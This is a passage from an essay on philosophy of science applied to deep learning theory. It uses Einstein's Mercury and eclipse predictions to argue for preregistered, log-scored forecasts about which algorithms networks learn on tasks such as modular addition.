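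That makes the result a good test even though the answer was old. However, the Einstein Papers Project's *The Einstein-Besso Manuscript* mentions a 1907 letter in which Einstein hoped that a new theory of gravitation would explain Mercury's orbit. Explaining the orbit was therefore part of the problem he set out to solve, so the result fails Zahar's original condition, although it can still be use-novel.

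In a 1913 manuscript, Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated Mercury's drift from an earlier version of general relativity and got only 18″. They looked for other effects that might account for the missing 25″ or so and found none. Einstein didn't publish the 18″ and kept working on that version for two more years. When he gave it up, he listed the failure to match Mercury's drift among his reasons.

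Mercury therefore helped Einstein decide which theory to abandon, even though it played no part in the final derivation. How much this weakens the evidence depends on how many theories he tried. Suppose that wrong theories would give drifts spread evenly between 0″ and 100″, so that each had a 10% chance of landing between 40″ and 50″. The chance that at least one would land there is 19% with two wrong theories and 88% with twenty. Historians can make a reasonable count of Einstein's attempts from his surviving notes and letters, but nobody can do the same for a theorist who tried several norms, activations or complexity measures and published the one that gave Fourier features.

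Janssen and Renn conclude that if missing more than half of the effect was no great problem in 1913, getting it exactly right in 1915 seems less important too. The same complaint applies when a theorist counts a match on modular addition as support but treats a mismatch, such as five frequencies where the theory implies 56, as outside the theory's scope. To avoid this, the theorist has to state the scope before seeing the result.

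Einstein's 1915 paper also contained a forecast in the strict sense, that the sun would bend a ray of light grazing its surface by 1.7″, twice what he had calculated before. British expeditions measured the bending during the eclipse of 1919. Two sets of results agreed with Einstein. A third appeared to contradict him, but the astronomers rejected it because the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. The philosopher Deborah Mayo defends that decision, while *Novelty and the 1919 eclipse experiments* partly sides with historians who were more suspicious of it. So even when a forecast clearly predates the measurements, people can still disagree about which data to count.

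### Overfitting and severe tests

The philosophers Hitchcock and Sober suggest in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that accommodation is a bad method only when nothing guards against overfitting, or fitting the noise in the data as well as the pattern. Readers who can see both the theory and the data can check for overfitting themselves. One way is to use the Akaike score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a model's best-fitting version gives to the data, minus the number of adjustable parameters. The higher the score, the better the model should predict new data.

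For example, a model with ten tuned numbers scores better than a model with one only if its log probability for the same data is more than 9 higher, which means it makes the data more than about 8,000 times as probable. The score doesn't depend on whether either theorist saw the data first.

But deep learning theorists make many choices that this score can't account for: an activation, a norm, a limit in which some quantity becomes very large or very small, and a definition of the predicted feature. According to Hitchcock and Sober, a successful forecast is most informative in this situation, because it shows that the theorist didn't tailor those choices to the new data.

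Mayo asks how likely a hypothesis would be to fail a test if it were false. By this standard, accommodating known data can be as good as forecasting new data. For example, a teacher who averages a class's test scores has built a hypothesis from the data, but it could hardly have fitted those data if it were wrong. But Mayo criticizes a study that compared many childhood experiences with many later traits and reported the strong correlations. With so many comparisons, some would probably look strong by chance. Searching every layer and attention head of a network for a predicted pattern carries the same risk unless the researcher decides in advance where to look or corrects for the size of the search.

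Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that accommodation has its own strength because people are less likely to have manipulated data, even slightly, in favor of a theory that didn't exist yet. Wu and colleagues' explanation of why networks prefer the standard representation has this advantage. They compared their ranking with frequencies that Chughtai and colleagues had published while expecting a different order, so nobody could have adjusted those frequencies to fit the new theory. People who judge their own forecasts lack this protection and need a substitute.

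### What the field asks of itself

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues set out what a mature theory should achieve. They call this theory learning mechanics, by analogy with physics, and want it to make "falsifiable quantitative predictions" that simple, repeatable experiments can check. They also want it to start from the actual rules of training and to state where it stops working.

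They are optimistic mainly because nothing in the process is hidden. The equation that updates the weights is known, and every weight can be recorded at every step, which few sciences can match. They attribute the slow progress to complexity, and expect simple laws for averages and totals even where the details are too complex to predict, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They answer the objection that decades of work have produced no such theory by arguing that the most interesting networks are recent and that major sciences usually took decades to develop.

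Simon and colleagues' best practical example is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In the usual set-up, the best learning rate changes as the network gets wider. A theory of how the starting weights and step sizes should depend on width led to a different set-up, in which the best rate stays nearly constant. Engineers can then find it on a small network and use it on a large one. This is a forecast about networks nobody has trained yet, although Simon and colleagues admit that the theory, which describes the limit of infinite width, doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths.

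They also say it would be decisive to calculate in advance how quickly a realistic network's error falls as the model and dataset grow. The error falls as a power of their size, and nobody can reliably predict the exponent for realistic networks. A theory of these scaling laws should let us calculate it.

It's reasonable to doubt that this amounts to a theory of deep learning. Much of the work it draws on explains facts that experimenters had already found. The clearest case of engineers using the results is the method for learning rates, but toy models or trial and error might have led to similar rules, so its success is only weak evidence for the larger mathematical structure.

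Simon and colleagues aim mainly to predict coarse statistics and leave learned algorithms to mechanistic interpretability, the field that takes trained networks apart. A theory could therefore predict a network's error throughout training and still give no reason to expect the Clock algorithm rather than the Pizza. Simon and colleagues also list Fourier features among the discoveries that interpretability researchers made and theorists took up afterwards, which agrees with the dates in the earlier sections. They leave open whether training minimizes some kind of complexity and, if so, which kind, such as program length, circuit size or the size of the weights.

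### Preregistration when experiments are cheap

Some sciences address these worries through preregistration, in which researchers publish a dated plan before they collect any data. Workshops at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, tried this in 2020 and 2021. Reviewers judged the plans, and the authors then ran the experiments and reported the results. The workshops showed that preregistration is possible in machine learning, but they were too small to show whether it leads to better theories, and it doesn't seem to have become common.

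The date on a prediction is also weaker evidence here than in most sciences. Einstein needed an eclipse to test his prediction about starlight, so he couldn't check the answer in private before publishing. Simon and colleagues rightly count the ease of running experiments among the field's great advantages, but it lets anyone train a small network on modular addition, look at the result, and register a "forecast" the next day.

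Someone other than the theorist should choose the test after the theory is public. If there are enough possible cases, the theorist can't have tried them all in advance. *Alternating Gradient Flows* and the minimum-degree rule both suit this kind of test well because they give forecasts for cases that nobody has tried. For instance, another group could draw the strengths of ten frequencies at random, and the formulas would have to predict the order in which the network learns them and the minimum waiting times.

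### A forecast that could fail

Suppose a theorist claims to know when a one-layer transformer will learn the Clock algorithm and when it will learn the Pizza algorithm. A forecast worth testing would have these parts.

1. **A dated public copy.** It has to appear before anyone trains or inspects the networks it covers.
2. **Fixed settings.** These include the modulus, width, type of attention, learning rule, weight decay and length of training. If the theory ranks algorithms by simplicity, it also needs an exact measure and a way to calculate it.
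3. **Candidate algorithms with probabilities.** They should add up to 1 and include a share for "something else".
4. **A rule for recognizing each candidate.** The forecaster tries it out on other networks first.
5. **The number of random seeds,** with a rule for which runs to leave out.
6. **A naive baseline.** This is a forecast by someone who doesn't use the theory.
7. **A promise to publish the result,** including a miss.

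The rule for recognising which algorithm a network has learned is probably the hardest part of the standard, since researchers dispute whether the Clock and Pizza algorithms differ at all. A forecaster who chooses the rule after seeing the results can almost always find one that fits the prediction. It would help if the people applying the rule didn't know what the theory had predicted for each network.

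Forecasters can easily forget to leave some probability for "something else." If they divide it all between two known algorithms, they rule out outcomes such as the third rule in Li and colleagues' bracket networks.

Rules for leaving out runs matter for the same reason the damaged mirror mattered in 1919. A forecaster may fairly exclude networks that never learned the task, but if they also exclude every network that is hard to interpret, the success rate will mostly reflect that choice.

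A forecast of a quantity, such as the amount of data at which a network starts to generalize, needs a range or a full probability distribution. A forecast of "about 40% of the data" can't be proven wrong unless the forecaster says how far from 40% the result must be to count as a miss.

### Scoring the forecast

The logarithmic score is a simple way to grade such forecasts. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, averaged over the runs. A perfect forecast scores 0, and any other forecast scores below 0.

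Suppose that 70 of 100 runs learn algorithm A and the other 30 learn B. A forecaster who gave A a probability of 0.8 gets

0.7 × ln 0.8 + 0.3 × ln 0.2 = −0.639.

Other forecasts would have scored as follows:

| Probability given to A | Average log score |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.693 |
| 0.65 | −0.616 |
| 0.70 | −0.611 |
| 0.80 | −0.639 |
| 0.95 | −0.935 |
| 1.00 | minus infinity |

The forecast of 0.8 was a little overconfident but still scored better than an even guess, as does any forecast between 0.5 and about 0.86. The forecast of 0.95 scored much worse than an even guess, although it correctly favored A. Counting hits would not have shown this difference, since every forecast above 0.5 picks A. Forecasting the true proportion always gives the best score, so forecasters have no reason to exaggerate or hedge.

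An even guess is easy to beat. Suppose that A had appeared in 65% of earlier runs with similar settings. Someone who knew nothing about the theory could have copied that figure and scored −0.616, which is better than the theorist's −0.639, so the theory would have added nothing. This happened with Li and colleagues' bracket networks, where training settings alone predicted better than attention patterns did. That advantage disappeared for new combinations of settings, so a theory can be most useful there.

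The score also penalizes surprises. If 10 of 100 networks learn something that isn't on the list, those runs lower the average score by 0.30 for a forecaster who gave "something else" a 5% probability, and by 0.46 for one who gave it 1%.

A test needs enough runs to tell the forecasts apart. An algorithm that appears 70% of the time will turn up in five or fewer of ten runs about 15% of the time, and a forecast of 50% would then look better than the correct one. With 100 runs, it will almost never appear in 50 or fewer. But 100 seeds with the same settings measure only one proportion, which a forecaster might get right by luck. Ten settings with 100 seeds each would test a theory far better than one setting with 1,000.

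### Would this reward trivial forecasts?

A forecaster could predict with probability 0.99 that networks trained on modular addition will have Fourier features, and receive a penalty close to zero. Popper argued that a confirmation should count only if the prediction was risky, meaning that we would have expected something else without the theory. Alan Musgrave made this more precise by asking whether the best rival theory makes the same prediction.

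If forecasters are scored by their lead over the baseline, they get no credit for predicting a known result. Anyone who has read Nanda and colleagues would also give Fourier features a probability of about 0.99, so the lead would be zero. With a weak baseline, forecasters could still get credit for common knowledge. If a forecaster lists ten algorithms, eight of them absurd, an even guess across them scores −2.30, and almost any informed person will beat it easily. The best protection is to collect baseline forecasts from researchers who know the field but don't hold the theory.

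This still leaves room for judgment about which questions are worth asking. A theorist who predicts the phases of individual waves better than the baseline has learned something real, but that result may be of little use to people who want to know which rule a network will follow on unfamiliar inputs.

### Theories that are still growing

Strict tests could also lead researchers to abandon good ideas too early. Einstein's 1913 theory failed to account for Mercury's orbit, and he was sensible to keep developing it. Most theories of learning are younger than general relativity was when the 1919 eclipse confirmed it. Researchers need known results, such as the Fourier algorithm, to find out which assumptions work. Simon and colleagues expect the theory of learning to develop this way.

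That is a good argument for publishing accommodations, and the standard allows it, limiting only what authors may claim. A derivation of a known result can be correct and useful, and it may be the best available explanation, but readers shouldn't give it the trust they would give a successful forecast. Authors could help readers tell the two apart by stating what they knew when they started, what they tried that didn't work, and what the theory implies about an untested case.

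Lakatos's approach is helpful here because he judged research programs over time. A theory's first few papers might reasonably only explain existing experimental results. If later versions still only explain the latest surprise, it becomes hard to see what the theory adds. Nobody has a good rule for how long to wait, but a new test may take days instead of years, which is a reason for less patience than Einstein needed.

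### From small networks to large ones

The standard is easiest to meet on small tasks, where researchers know several candidate algorithms and can train hundreds of networks. Success there may not carry over to language models. Simon and colleagues also warn that a theory that fails on small tasks may still work on realistic ones. They expect learning mechanics to break down in many small or handcrafted cases, and accept this to keep the theory simple for realistic cases.

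A theory's supporters may be right to exempt it from small, handcrafted tasks such as modular addition, group composition and bracket strings, but these are the tasks where researchers can best check which algorithm a network has learned. Supporters who claim this exemption should state beforehand where the theory does apply and what would refute it there. Otherwise they could count a success on modular addition as evidence for the theory while dismissing a failure.

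Theorists could test whether a result holds at other network sizes by forecasting the trend as well as the result. Before training networks of increasing width or depth, they would register whether the share that learn a given algorithm will rise, fall or stay the same. The method for learning rates earned its reputation by passing a similar test, since it had to work on networks much larger than those used for tuning.

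Nobody can afford 100 training runs of the largest models. But a forecast can still be made after training, as long as nobody has yet inspected the model for what the forecast predicts. Researchers could register forecasts about released models, covering many tasks instead of many seeds, and outsiders could choose the tasks. A hundred results from one model would be weaker evidence than results from a hundred separately trained networks, because they all depend on the same training run. In most cases the forecasts would also have to be about behavior, because nobody yet has a reliable rule for recognizing an algorithm inside a model of that size.
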